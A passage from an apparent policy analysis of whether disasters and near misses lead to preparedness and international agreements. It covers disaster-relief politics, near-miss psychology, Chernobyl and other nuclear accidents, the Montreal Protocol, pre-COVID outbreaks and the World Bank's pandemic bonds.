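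On these estimates, a president who spent $291 million on preparedness, about a dollar for every American in 2000, would prevent about $2.1 billion of damage in the next cycle and about $4.4 billion in total, but would win no votes. Spending the same amount on relief would win him nearly 11,000 votes and prevent no measurable future damage. That is a small number of votes in a national election, but he would gain them at no personal expense, while the country would bear the damage that preparedness could have prevented.

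Healy and Malhotra found no statistically clear loss of votes for presidents from disaster damage, although they thought damage close to an election might hurt. A president who neglects the levees may therefore lose few votes when they break, and can then send money to the victims. Federal spending fits these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

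Healy and Malhotra also tested whether disasters lead to more preparation. Counties that suffered more damage received more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending, even though government policy in the earlier years reserved some preparedness money for places that disasters had recently hit. The later study by Nohrstedt and colleagues also found little effect, although it used different data and relied on governments' own scores rather than dollars spent.

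It is less clear why voters behave like this. They rewarded only relief paid to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not collective relief such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, we can't tell from the study whether voters are indifferent to preparedness or just like receiving cheques. If it is the latter, a government might make preparedness more popular by paying people to strengthen their own roofs.

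Another possibility is that voters don't know what preparedness achieves. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in the journal *Political Behavior*, which concluded that people oppose this spending because they lack information about its benefits, not because they lack experience with disasters. Living through a disaster may not give them that information, since people hit by a hurricane see the relief trucks but not how much damage a better levee would have prevented.

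Some disasters do change policy. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Congress reorganised FEMA and voted $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. In California, 64% of voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control in 2006, after a campaign that invoked Katrina. Many of those voters lived far from the levees concerned. A shocking enough disaster can therefore make preparedness popular, even in places far from where it happened.

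But the interest faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't explain all of it. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, which led to a federal project to improve the city's defences. The project was due for completion in 1978, but officials postponed the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit.

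### How people read a near miss

A near miss gives politicians an even weaker case for action, since there are no victims to compensate. People may also take it as evidence that they are safe.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley argue that managers tend to judge a near miss as a success, and so feel safer. In their account, a near miss can lower the risk people feel without changing the risk they could calculate. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. This let them separate the influence of the near misses from that of the failure data.

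Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can reassure or alarm people, depending on how they see it. They define near misses narrowly, as good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that somebody averted by a heroic last-minute effort. Their cases include a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier decisions, according to the abstract that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened encourages precautions instead.

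Suppose a hurricane turns away ten miles from a town. One resident concludes that the town has now survived four hurricane warnings and that the forecasters exaggerate. Researchers call this a "resilient" reading, meaning that the resident thinks the defences held. Another resident thinks that ten miles is close and the town was lucky, which researchers call a "vulnerable" reading.

Near misses seem to reassure experts too. Newswise reports that in studies of flooding and hurricanes by the same three researchers, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. However, an article published by AIHA, an American association for occupational health specialists, claims that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened, and that most other people see them as false alarms.

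How people read a near miss also depends on their temperament. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures how strongly someone tends towards either reading. Scores on the questionnaire also predicted how people responded to an imaginary near miss. Members of a cabinet or board may therefore disagree about a near miss even when they accept the same facts.

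These experiments concern individual choices, often about imaginary situations, and much of the research comes from one small group. Unlike a person deciding whether to evacuate, governments can appoint investigators and take months to think. Still, the findings give a reason to doubt that the lesson of a near miss will be obvious, and they suggest that its effect on policy depends partly on who describes it first.

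People are sometimes right to find a near miss reassuring. If a flood rises to a metre below the top of a levee that engineers designed for a flood of that size, the defences held. But reassurance is a mistake when the defences nearly failed, and simple arithmetic shows how large that mistake can be.

A hypothetical plant has three independent safeguards. Its managers are 95% sure that each safeguard fails in one of 100 emergencies, so all three would fail together in one of a million. They allow a 5% chance that each fails in one of ten, so all three would fail together in one of a thousand. Then, in an emergency, two safeguards fail, but the third holds and nobody is hurt.

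If the safeguards are good, exactly two of them will fail in about 3 emergencies in 10,000. If they are bad, this will happen in about 270 in 10,000, or ninety times as often. By Bayes' rule, the managers should now be about 83% sure that the safeguards are bad, and their estimate of the chance of a disaster in the next emergency should rise about sixteenfold, from roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,200. The system did prevent a disaster this time, but the managers would be wrong to conclude that it is reliable.

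### The cases people remember

All of this seems to conflict with the many lists of accidents that changed the world, mainly because of selection bias. People compile these lists from events they remember, and they often remember an event because a law or treaty followed it.

In his lecture, Birkland showed his audience six earthquakes that had each triggered a change in policy. He then explained that he had left out hurricanes because he knew of only one with a comparable influence. This was a good way to introduce a comparison between the two hazards, but anyone who saw only the earthquake slides would have concluded that disasters reliably lead to reform.

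Lists of remembered disasters can greatly overstate how often disasters change policy. Suppose that 100 serious events occur and 10 of them lead to reform. Historians remember 9 of those 10, but only 9 of the other 90. Half of the 18 events they remember changed policy, although the true rate is one in ten. Lists of ignored warnings have the opposite fault, because investigators rarely look for warnings that people ignored without consequence.

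Nohrstedt and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting from a database of events rather than a list of reforms. They drew 10,976 events from it for 1970 to 2011, the great majority of which are probably forgotten outside the affected area. But the database includes an event only if it kills at least ten people, affects at least a hundred, or leads to a state of emergency or an appeal for international help. Most near misses meet none of these criteria. There is no comparable worldwide register of near misses across technologies and hazards, so nobody can say what share of them changed policy.

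A fairer test would choose the events before looking at what followed. For outbreaks, WHO's emergency declarations come close to such a sample, because officials made them without knowing which outbreaks would lead to reform. Industrial accidents and environmental discoveries are harder to sample. Chernobyl and the ozone hole are famous partly because of the agreements that followed, so they can help explain how a shock leads to an agreement, but not how often that happens.

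## When have technological accidents led to international agreements?

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted two treaties on subjects they had declined to cover by treaty after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The two accidents are unusually informative as a pair because governments responded differently to nearly the same proposal. Three other cases are useful comparisons: the Fukushima accident of 2011, the ozone hole that scientists reported in 1985, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Cuban crisis was a confrontation between governments, not an accident, but it was a near miss, and two agreements about nuclear weapons followed it.

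### What governments turned down after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 injured nobody, and the United States responded mostly with domestic measures. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission two weeks later. The commission's report led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make major reforms to operator training and emergency planning.

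That December the American nuclear industry also set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sets standards, inspects its members' plants and circulates reports of faults so that plants can learn from each other's near misses. In an NRC transcript, one of INPO's leaders explains that many in the industry had come to agree that "we had equated safety with compliance with regulation". The damaged reactor remained its owner's responsibility. Another power company, FirstEnergy, later took over that responsibility and did not pass it to a decommissioning firm until 2020.

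Abroad, the accident mattered most to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body through which governments cooperate on civil nuclear energy. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, Sigvard Eklund, then its Director General, recommended two conventions, one requiring governments to report nuclear accidents promptly and the other arranging for them to help each other. The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member governments sit, turned him down because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. At the Board's first meeting after the accident, France, West Germany, Canada and Britain had stressed that safety was ultimately a national responsibility.

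Proposals for an international agreement on nuclear accidents predated Chernobyl. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the IAEA Board gave up on a draft assistance agreement in the 1960s because it considered one unattainable. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly proposed preparing a convention, but the prevailing view was that negotiations would take time and that advice should come first. The IAEA issued voluntary guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

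Eklund saw a gap in international law and proposed a way to fill it, but the governments on the Board did not think the gap was worth a treaty. So the lack of a treaty after Three Mile Island can't be explained, as some people suggest, by the accident having revealed only American failings.

### Five months in 1986

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant lost control of a reactor during a test, and explosions destroyed it. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later.

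Soviet officials had ignored several warnings from their own reactors before the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. Accidents at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and at another Chernobyl unit in 1982 revealed major weaknesses in the same design, the RBMK. In 1983, people at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the control rod flaw that probably contributed to the explosion. Fischer writes that the nuclear authorities knew about the design's defects and did little or nothing to correct them. They also seem to have learned little from Three Mile Island.

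Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, went to Moscow in early May. The Board approved work on two conventions in May and June, experts drafted them in July and August, and the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident. The experts could start from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so there was no argument about who should host the talks. The Soviet government had also become much more willing to cooperate, and at a meeting in August Soviet experts spoke frankly about most of the reactor's defects.

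The notification convention needed only three states' consent to enter into force, and it took effect after a month. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

### What the two conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. It requires the state concerned to tell the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and then to supply whatever it knows about the release, its probable cause and the weather that will carry it. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.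 A state joining the convention can opt out of its provisions on arbitration and the International Court of Justice.

The *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) allows a state to ask others for experts, equipment or medical treatment. Those states must answer promptly, but they can refuse. The state that asked must repay them for any help they don't offer for free. Brazil made the first request in 1987, the year after the convention was adopted.

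Governments had promised to share information and to consider requests for help. Neither convention required the Soviet Union, or any other country where an accident starts, to compensate its neighbours for ruined crops. The conventions also set no rules for designing or running reactors, although the RBMK's design was a major cause of the disaster. The Soviet Union could therefore keep running its RBMKs without breaking either convention, and 17 or 18 were still in service there according to a 1989 article by the lawyer Berthold Moser, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted.

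The General Conference that adopted the conventions also agreed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear industry. Governments had hardly changed their position on this since 1979.

No treaty covered the siting, design and operation of nuclear power plants until the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. It requires its parties to write national reports, which the other parties review every three years. It relies on their common interest in safety and contains no penalties, so lawyers call it an "incentive convention". Its drafters left out any reference to the IAEA's detailed safety codes because they worried about fixing standards that would need to change. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA credit the reviews with significant progress, but that judgement comes from IAEA lawyers, whose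 agency helps to run the treaty.

Plant operators organised themselves sooner. In May 1989 the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) held its first meeting in Moscow. Its members review each other's plants and share reports of faults, as INPO's do. Although Three Mile Island produced no treaty, it led to the creation of INPO, which served as the model for WANO once operators wanted an international organisation.

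Much of the money for making Soviet-designed reactors safer came from abroad. The European Union, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and several governments, including those of Germany, Japan and the United States, paid for or ran programmes. By 1996 experts thought that a repeat of the sequence of events was no longer practically possible. But Fischer reports that progress on the other recommended improvements varied considerably, and that it was far from clear whether Western governments would provide the rest of the money.

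### Fukushima and the limits of a second disaster

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Officials rated the accident at 7, the highest level on the international scale, which only Chernobyl had reached before. The international response took about as long as it had after Chernobyl in 1986. According to the IAEA's *Developing Action Plan*, ministers met in June and asked the Director General for a draft plan on nuclear safety, and the IAEA's Board adopted the plan on 13 September.

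This time, however, the result was voluntary. The plan has 12 main actions, covering subjects such as safety assessments and emergency preparedness. Solar Daily's *UN nuclear chief calls for post Fukushima action* reports that earlier drafts would have put a tenth of the world's nuclear plants through peer review within three years, but this target was dropped. DW's *'Too weak'* (2011) explains that the final version allowed IAEA safety checks only "upon request". Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) describes the IAEA as seeking a middle way between governments that wanted more binding rules and others that wanted safety to remain a strictly national matter.

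Canada told the Board that people would see the plan as "a timid response" (Claims Journal, 2011). Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* lists Germany and France among the other disappointed countries. All three had defended national responsibility in 1979, so some governments had changed their minds, but too few did. In 2015 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety considered a Swiss proposal to add stricter design requirements to the treaty, but adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

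Governments agreed to binding measures after Chernobyl in 1986 but only voluntary ones after Fukushima in 2011, partly because they were being asked for different things. By 2011, they already had treaties on notification, assistance and nuclear safety, and a senior IAEA lawyer quoted in the IAEA's *International legal instruments corroborate liability safety regimes* says that the main emphasis was on carrying them out effectively. The obvious remaining step was to make outside checks on reactors compulsory. Governments had resisted binding safety standards since at least 1974, when the IAEA's Board decided that the agency's new codes would be recommendations, and they rejected mandatory rules again in the 1980s. Chernobyl did not overcome that resistance either, so the voluntary response in 2011 does not by itself show that Fukushima was a weaker warning.

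### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Industry lobbied against regulation for years. Meanwhile, the United Nations Environment Programme brought governments together, and in March 1985 they adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but not to reduce CFCs.

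In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They later tightened it into an almost complete phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol imposed costs on the companies that made and used CFCs. However, DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready within about five years if regulation created a market for them, so it could expect to sell the replacements. The protocol gave developing countries more time, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund to help them pay for the change.

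The ozone hole is a weaker example of a shock producing a treaty than its reputation suggests. It made the problem vivid, but the talks were already under way, and when governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. Research flights over Antarctica were still going on that month. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had disregarded the hole for this reason and relied on the broader theory. Public alarm may still have influenced their governments.

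### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the "hotline", and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

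Negotiators had done most of the work on the test ban treaty before the crisis. Talks had begun in 1958, and the Americans and British had presented a draft of a limited ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The main obstacle to a full ban was a dispute over inspections inside the Soviet Union. The treaty avoided this dispute by allowing underground tests, so the signatories gave up fairly little and continued to develop new weapons. Many people also wanted a ban because atmospheric tests were spreading radioactive fallout.

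The crisis probably gave both leaders a stronger motive to settle, since years of deadlock ended within ten months. Of the five cases, it is the only near miss that preceded a binding agreement between governments. But it was unusual, because the leaders it frightened could sign the treaty themselves.

### Do five conditions explain the difference?

One comparison of historical crises and COVID-19 proposes that an international agreement is more likely when a suitable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political incentives align, and somebody has a workable solution ready. The last two conditions closely resemble Kingdon's politics and solution streams, while the other three are more specific to international agreements.

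| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Solution ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Voluntary guidelines |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on notification and assistance | Yes | Two conventions |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Voluntary plan |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not yet for the hole itself | Expected | Yes, by 1987 | Nearly | Binding cuts |
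| Cuban crisis | Partly: talks, but no agency | Yes | Threatened | Yes, by mid-1963 | Yes | Hotline and partial test ban |

Fukushima is the most useful case because it shows that a respected institution and a clear cause are not enough to produce an international agreement. The IAEA had existed for more than fifty years, and nobody doubted where the radiation came from. There were also proposals to make outside reviews regular, and the IAEA had been carrying out such reviews on request since the 1980s. But the accident did little harm outside Japan, and governments did not agree on what to do. Three Mile Island also did little harm abroad, and governments did not agree on a response then either, so these two cases don't show which factor mattered more.

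The condition of political alignment also explains nothing if we infer alignment from the fact that governments signed a treaty, because it then means only that governments agree when they are ready to agree. It is useful only if we can observe alignment before the treaty. DuPont's change of position in 1986, for example, was visible a year before the Montreal Protocol.

"Harm across borders" also needs a more careful definition. Chernobyl's fallout reached much of Europe, but Fischer cites a United Nations estimate that even the most affected region outside the Soviet Union would receive an average dose of 1.2 millisieverts over 70 years, compared with about 170 from natural sources. Contaminated milk and vegetables, conflicting national rules on what was safe to eat, and two days of Soviet silence probably alarmed governments more than the medical harm did. In the ozone and Cuban cases,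 most of the harm had not yet happened. In all three successes, governments believed that the danger could reach their own people and that they could not remove it alone.

A simpler but incomplete explanation is that governments agree quickly to things that require little of them. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions required little, and the test ban left an alternative open. The Montreal Protocol was expensive, took much longer and depended on substitutes. But a notification convention would have required just as little in 1979, when the Board refused to negotiate one. Chernobyl must have made a difference, most likely by showing governments what happens when a neighbour says nothing, which no guideline had prevented.

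We can't conclude much more than this from five cases. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover at most five of them. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes it easier to see "political alignment" where a treaty followed. The cases were also chosen partly because they are famous.

Including less famous accidents might change the answer. In the 1950s an accident at the Soviet reprocessing plant near Kyshtym heavily contaminated a large region and several rivers. The Soviet government kept it secret for decades, and it led to no international agreement. Chernobyl might also have stayed secret for longer if the wind had not carried fallout to Sweden.

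## Did the outbreaks before COVID-19 leave the world better prepared?

Several places that had suffered badly from an earlier outbreak were well prepared for COVID-19, but the world as a whole was not. Between 2003 and 2016, SARS, two influenza scares, MERS and Ebola each led to new laws, agencies or funds somewhere. By 2020 some of these worked well and others had run out of money. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out as their terms required, but critics said the money came too late.

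### SARS

After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn each other promptly of nuclear accidents, but in 2002 they had no such agreement about new diseases. The International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China broke no international rule when it said little about SARS for the first few months. The 2005 revision required governments to report possible health emergencies of any cause, and it allowed WHO to ask them about events it had learned of from news reports and other unofficial sources.

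The revision also required states to build basic capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, by 2012. By 2014, only about a third had told WHO that they had done so. The Regulations contained no penalties and provided no funding.

COVID-19 tested the international warning system as well as preparedness capacities. When WHO's Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 30 January 2020, WHO knew of fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. Governments still had time to act, but *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Sirleaf, 2024) reports that many officials took "PHEIC" for bureaucratic jargon. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, had led an independent review of the international response.

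The places SARS hit hardest went further than the Regulations required. Taiwan set up a national health command centre in 2004 and changed its law so that one body could direct all the ministries during an epidemic. Hong Kong founded a Centre for Health Protection in the same year and gave its government new emergency powers in 2008. Singapore toughened its quarantine law during the outbreak and opened a 330-bed hospital for infectious diseases in 2019.

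Taiwan's reforms worked best during COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported the first cluster of cases, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Taiwan, with more than 23 million people, recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. It is not a member of WHO, so the Regulations can explain little of its success. Singapore also kept deaths very low, but its plans left out the crowded dormitories where migrant workers lived, and most of its cases in 2020 occurred there.

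China also reformed its emergency management after SARS. SMU City Perspectives, a Singapore Management University publication, describes the crisis as an opportunity for reform, although scholars had been discussing a more risk-based approach since the late 1990s. As with the International Health Regulations, the outbreak sped up a change that had already begun. China also built an online system for hospitals to report suspicious infections directly to the national authorities, but in December 2019 hospitals in Wuhan reported their first cases to local officials instead.

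The stockpiles that governments built after outbreaks lasted less well than the laws they passed. After SARS killed more than 40 people in Ontario, the Canadian province bought about 55 million respirator masks. Most had expired by 2017, and the province had not replaced them.

### Two influenza scares

The United States began to prepare seriously for a pandemic in 2005 because of H5N1, a bird flu that had not infected any Americans. The virus was spreading through poultry in Asia and had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In November President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, and Congress provided most of it within eight months. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary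 market.

H5N1 is an important exception to the finding that near misses seldom worry people enough. It did no harm in the United States, yet it led to a budget, an agency and a national plan. However, Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans two months before Bush's request, so his administration had a strong motive to look prepared for the next disaster. The agency, BARDA, was also meant to repair a 2004 programme against bioterrorism that had failed to interest large drug companies. BARDA lasted, and in 2020 it helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines.

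H5N1 also led indirectly to an international agreement. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to WHO because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of talks, governments agreed on a framework under which manufacturers receive samples and in return set aside some of their vaccines and pay towards preparedness. The framework applies only to influenza, so it did not help against COVID-19.

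The 2009 pandemic came from a different influenza virus, H1N1, and was much milder than planners had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated the true number for the first year at 150,000 to 575,000. Because the pandemic was mild, many people concluded that governments had overreacted. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but fewer than one in ten French people took it, and the health minister was widely mocked.

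An independent review for WHO concluded almost the opposite in 2011, finding that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic and had been lucky that the 2009 pandemic was mild. It proposed a $100 million emergency fund for WHO, which governments set up only after Ebola had killed thousands of people.

Both countries then let their stocks of masks run down. The US government sent out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile in 2009 and never replaced most of them, because budgets were tight and the stockpile's managers gave priority to drugs against anthrax and smallpox. In March 2020 it had about 12 million usable respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. France's stock fell from more than a billion masks in 2009 to about 117 million in early 2020, and hardly any of those were respirators.

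A warning that turns out mild can leave a country worse prepared than before. Governments used up the supplies, and the politicians who had bought them became an example of what to avoid.

### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. He visited several hospitals before doctors recognised the disease. The outbreak spread mostly inside hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government refused to name the affected hospitals for more than two weeks.

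The reforms directly addressed what had gone wrong. The government raised the head of its disease-control agency to the rank of vice-minister and hired more epidemic investigators. New laws let them trace infected people through phone and payment records and required the government to tell the public where those people had been. Regulators could now also approve new diagnostic tests quickly during an emergency.

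South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January 2020, a week after the country's first case of COVID-19, and promised them fast approval. The regulator approved the first commercial test on 4 February, when the country had fewer than twenty known cases. By the end of the year, fewer than 1,000 of South Korea's about 52 million people had died of COVID-19.

The law alone does not explain why South Korea expanded testing faster than the United States. The United States had allowed emergency approval of tests since 2004, and the two countries found their first cases at almost the same time. But the test made by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a faulty component, and until 29 February 2020 emergency rules prevented most other laboratories from using their own tests without prior permission. South Korean officials had a similar power to approve tests, but they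 also remembered a recent outbreak in which tests and information had come too late.

MERS is probably the best example before 2020 of a warning that changed policy, because South Korea's reforms passed all four tests of lasting change. It was also an unusually easy case. A different party had come to power in 2017, but the country faced a related virus less than five years after MERS, before officials could forget the lesson or the money could run out.

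### Ebola and the new institutions

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2013 and 2016. WHO declared an emergency in August 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had called the epidemic unprecedented more than four months earlier, and had warned that it was out of control about seven weeks before the declaration. Critics blamed WHO for the delay, and governments blamed the lack of a vaccine and readily available money.

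Each complaint led to a new body or fund. WHO created an emergency fund in 2015, and in 2016 it added a Health Emergencies Programme with its own staff and budget. In January 2017 several governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. The World Bank designed pandemic bonds.

WHO and its partners responded clearly faster to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 than they had to the 2014 epidemic. In May 2018, health workers there began giving people an experimental vaccine about two weeks after the government announced an outbreak, which ended in July after 33 deaths. A second outbreak began days later in a region at war. It lasted almost two years and killed nearly 2,300 people, although more than 300,000 received the vaccine. The faster response could not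 make up for armed attacks on clinics and local distrust. CEPI was also ready for COVID-19 and was funding three vaccine projects by late January 2020.

Clark and Sirleaf report that donors spent just $374 million of their health aid on preparedness in poor countries in 2019. They estimate that poor and middle-income countries need another $10–15 billion a year from abroad, about 27 to 40 times as much. They also say governments shelved too many of the reports on earlier outbreaks, including Ebola. The White House set up an office for global health security after the Ebola epidemic, then merged it into other offices in 2018.

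### A trigger agreed in advance: the pandemic bonds

The pandemic bonds were supposed to remove the need for a political decision. Governments often wait too long to recognise an emergency, so the World Bank tried to define one in advance.

The bonds were part of the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that an investor in a pandemic bond lends money and receives interest, but loses some or all of the loan if a specified outbreak occurs. The Bank sold $320 million of these bonds in 2017 and arranged another $105 million of cover with reinsurance companies through "swaps", which worked like insurance policies. Donors, including Germany, Japan and Australia, paid the premiums. If an outbreak met the conditions, the money would go to the world's poorest countries as grants.

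The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases, and more than 20% of all cases were confirmed;
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank;
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each;
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to a formula applied by AIR Worldwide, an independent risk-modelling firm.

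COVID-19 eventually met them all.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China reports the outbreak, and the 12 weeks begin |
| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 24 March | The 12 weeks end |
| 31 March | Growth in cases first meets the formula |
| 13 April | The two weeks of data needed to confirm this are complete |
| 16 April | Date of AIR Worldwide's report that the outbreak qualifies |
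| 27 April | The facility divides the money among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them |

The growth condition was the last to be met. Its formula counted cases only in eligible countries, which excluded the epidemics in Italy and Spain. China was eligible, and the sharp fall in its new cases probably hid the growth in other eligible countries for some weeks.

The payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the $425 million total cover. The cover came in two classes. Class B, worth $150 million, paid out in full. Class A, worth $275 million, was mainly for influenza, and only 16.67% of it, about $45.84 million, was available for a coronavirus.

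Critics said the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out late. The virus had killed almost 150,000 people by the time of AIR Worldwide's report, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). Tacheva and colleagues cite a calculation that the bonds' design would have kept the money from arriving before 9 April even if every condition had been met as early as possible. They also cite WHO's estimates for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when the monthly cost of an effective response rose from $5 million to $490 million in roughly the time the bonds needed to pay. Countries that the virus had not yet reached could get nothing, although keeping it out would have been cheapest for them.

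The World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) argued that the money had come early for the recipient countries, which had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the conditions. This is a fair point, since the epidemic reached most of them later than it reached Europe. But according to the same announcement, their total had risen more than sevenfold, to 35,195, by 24 April, the week in which the facility allocated the money.

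The bonds had already failed to pay out for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They would have paid $45 million after 250 deaths, but only if at least 20 people had also died in a second country. The long outbreak killed nearly 2,300 people there but only a few in neighbouring Uganda. The facility's only help against Ebola was $61.4 million for the two Congolese outbreaks, from a separate pot of donors' money that a committee could spend at its discretion.

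People had criticised the design before COVID-19. LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019) reports research that reached the conclusion in its title in October 2019. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Insurance Journal that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. Investors would have demanded much higher interest for a bond that paid out early in an outbreak. Even with these triggers, investors received premiums of 6.9% and 11.5% a year on the two classes of bond.

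Donors came out ahead because a pandemic occurred within three years, paying $107.2 million in premiums for a payout of $195.84 million. Tacheva and colleagues report an estimate that the insurance cost $39 million a year for an expected payout of $20 million. Insurance normally costs more than its expected payout, but it can still be worth buying for someone who could not otherwise afford the loss. Jonas objected that the World Bank could afford the loss, because it already had billions for emergencies in poor countries. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and once the Bank's chief economist, compared the scheme to "me insuring my toaster".

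The scheme also has defenders. A manager at the reinsurer Swiss Re told Insurance Journal that agreeing on rules and money in advance was still a sound idea, and that a second attempt would be better. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, an opinion piece in Devex, argued against shelving the scheme in the middle of a pandemic. The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020, and it closed the whole facility in April 2021.

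The bonds could have been designed to pay when WHO declared an emergency. The facility would then have had the money eleven weeks sooner, and it would also have paid for Ebola in 2019. But a WHO declaration is a judgement, and investors might have feared that officials would make it more readily with several hundred million dollars at stake. Naming the evidence in advance prevents people from explaining a warning away afterwards, but they can still argue about the threshold, and whoever stands to pay will want it high. In 2017 the Bank and its investors chose a trigger that was more certain but slower.

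### The emergencies that changed little

The outbreaks that WHO declared emergencies are a fairer sample than a few famous ones. There were five before COVID-19: H1N1 in 2009, polio and West African Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, and Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019.

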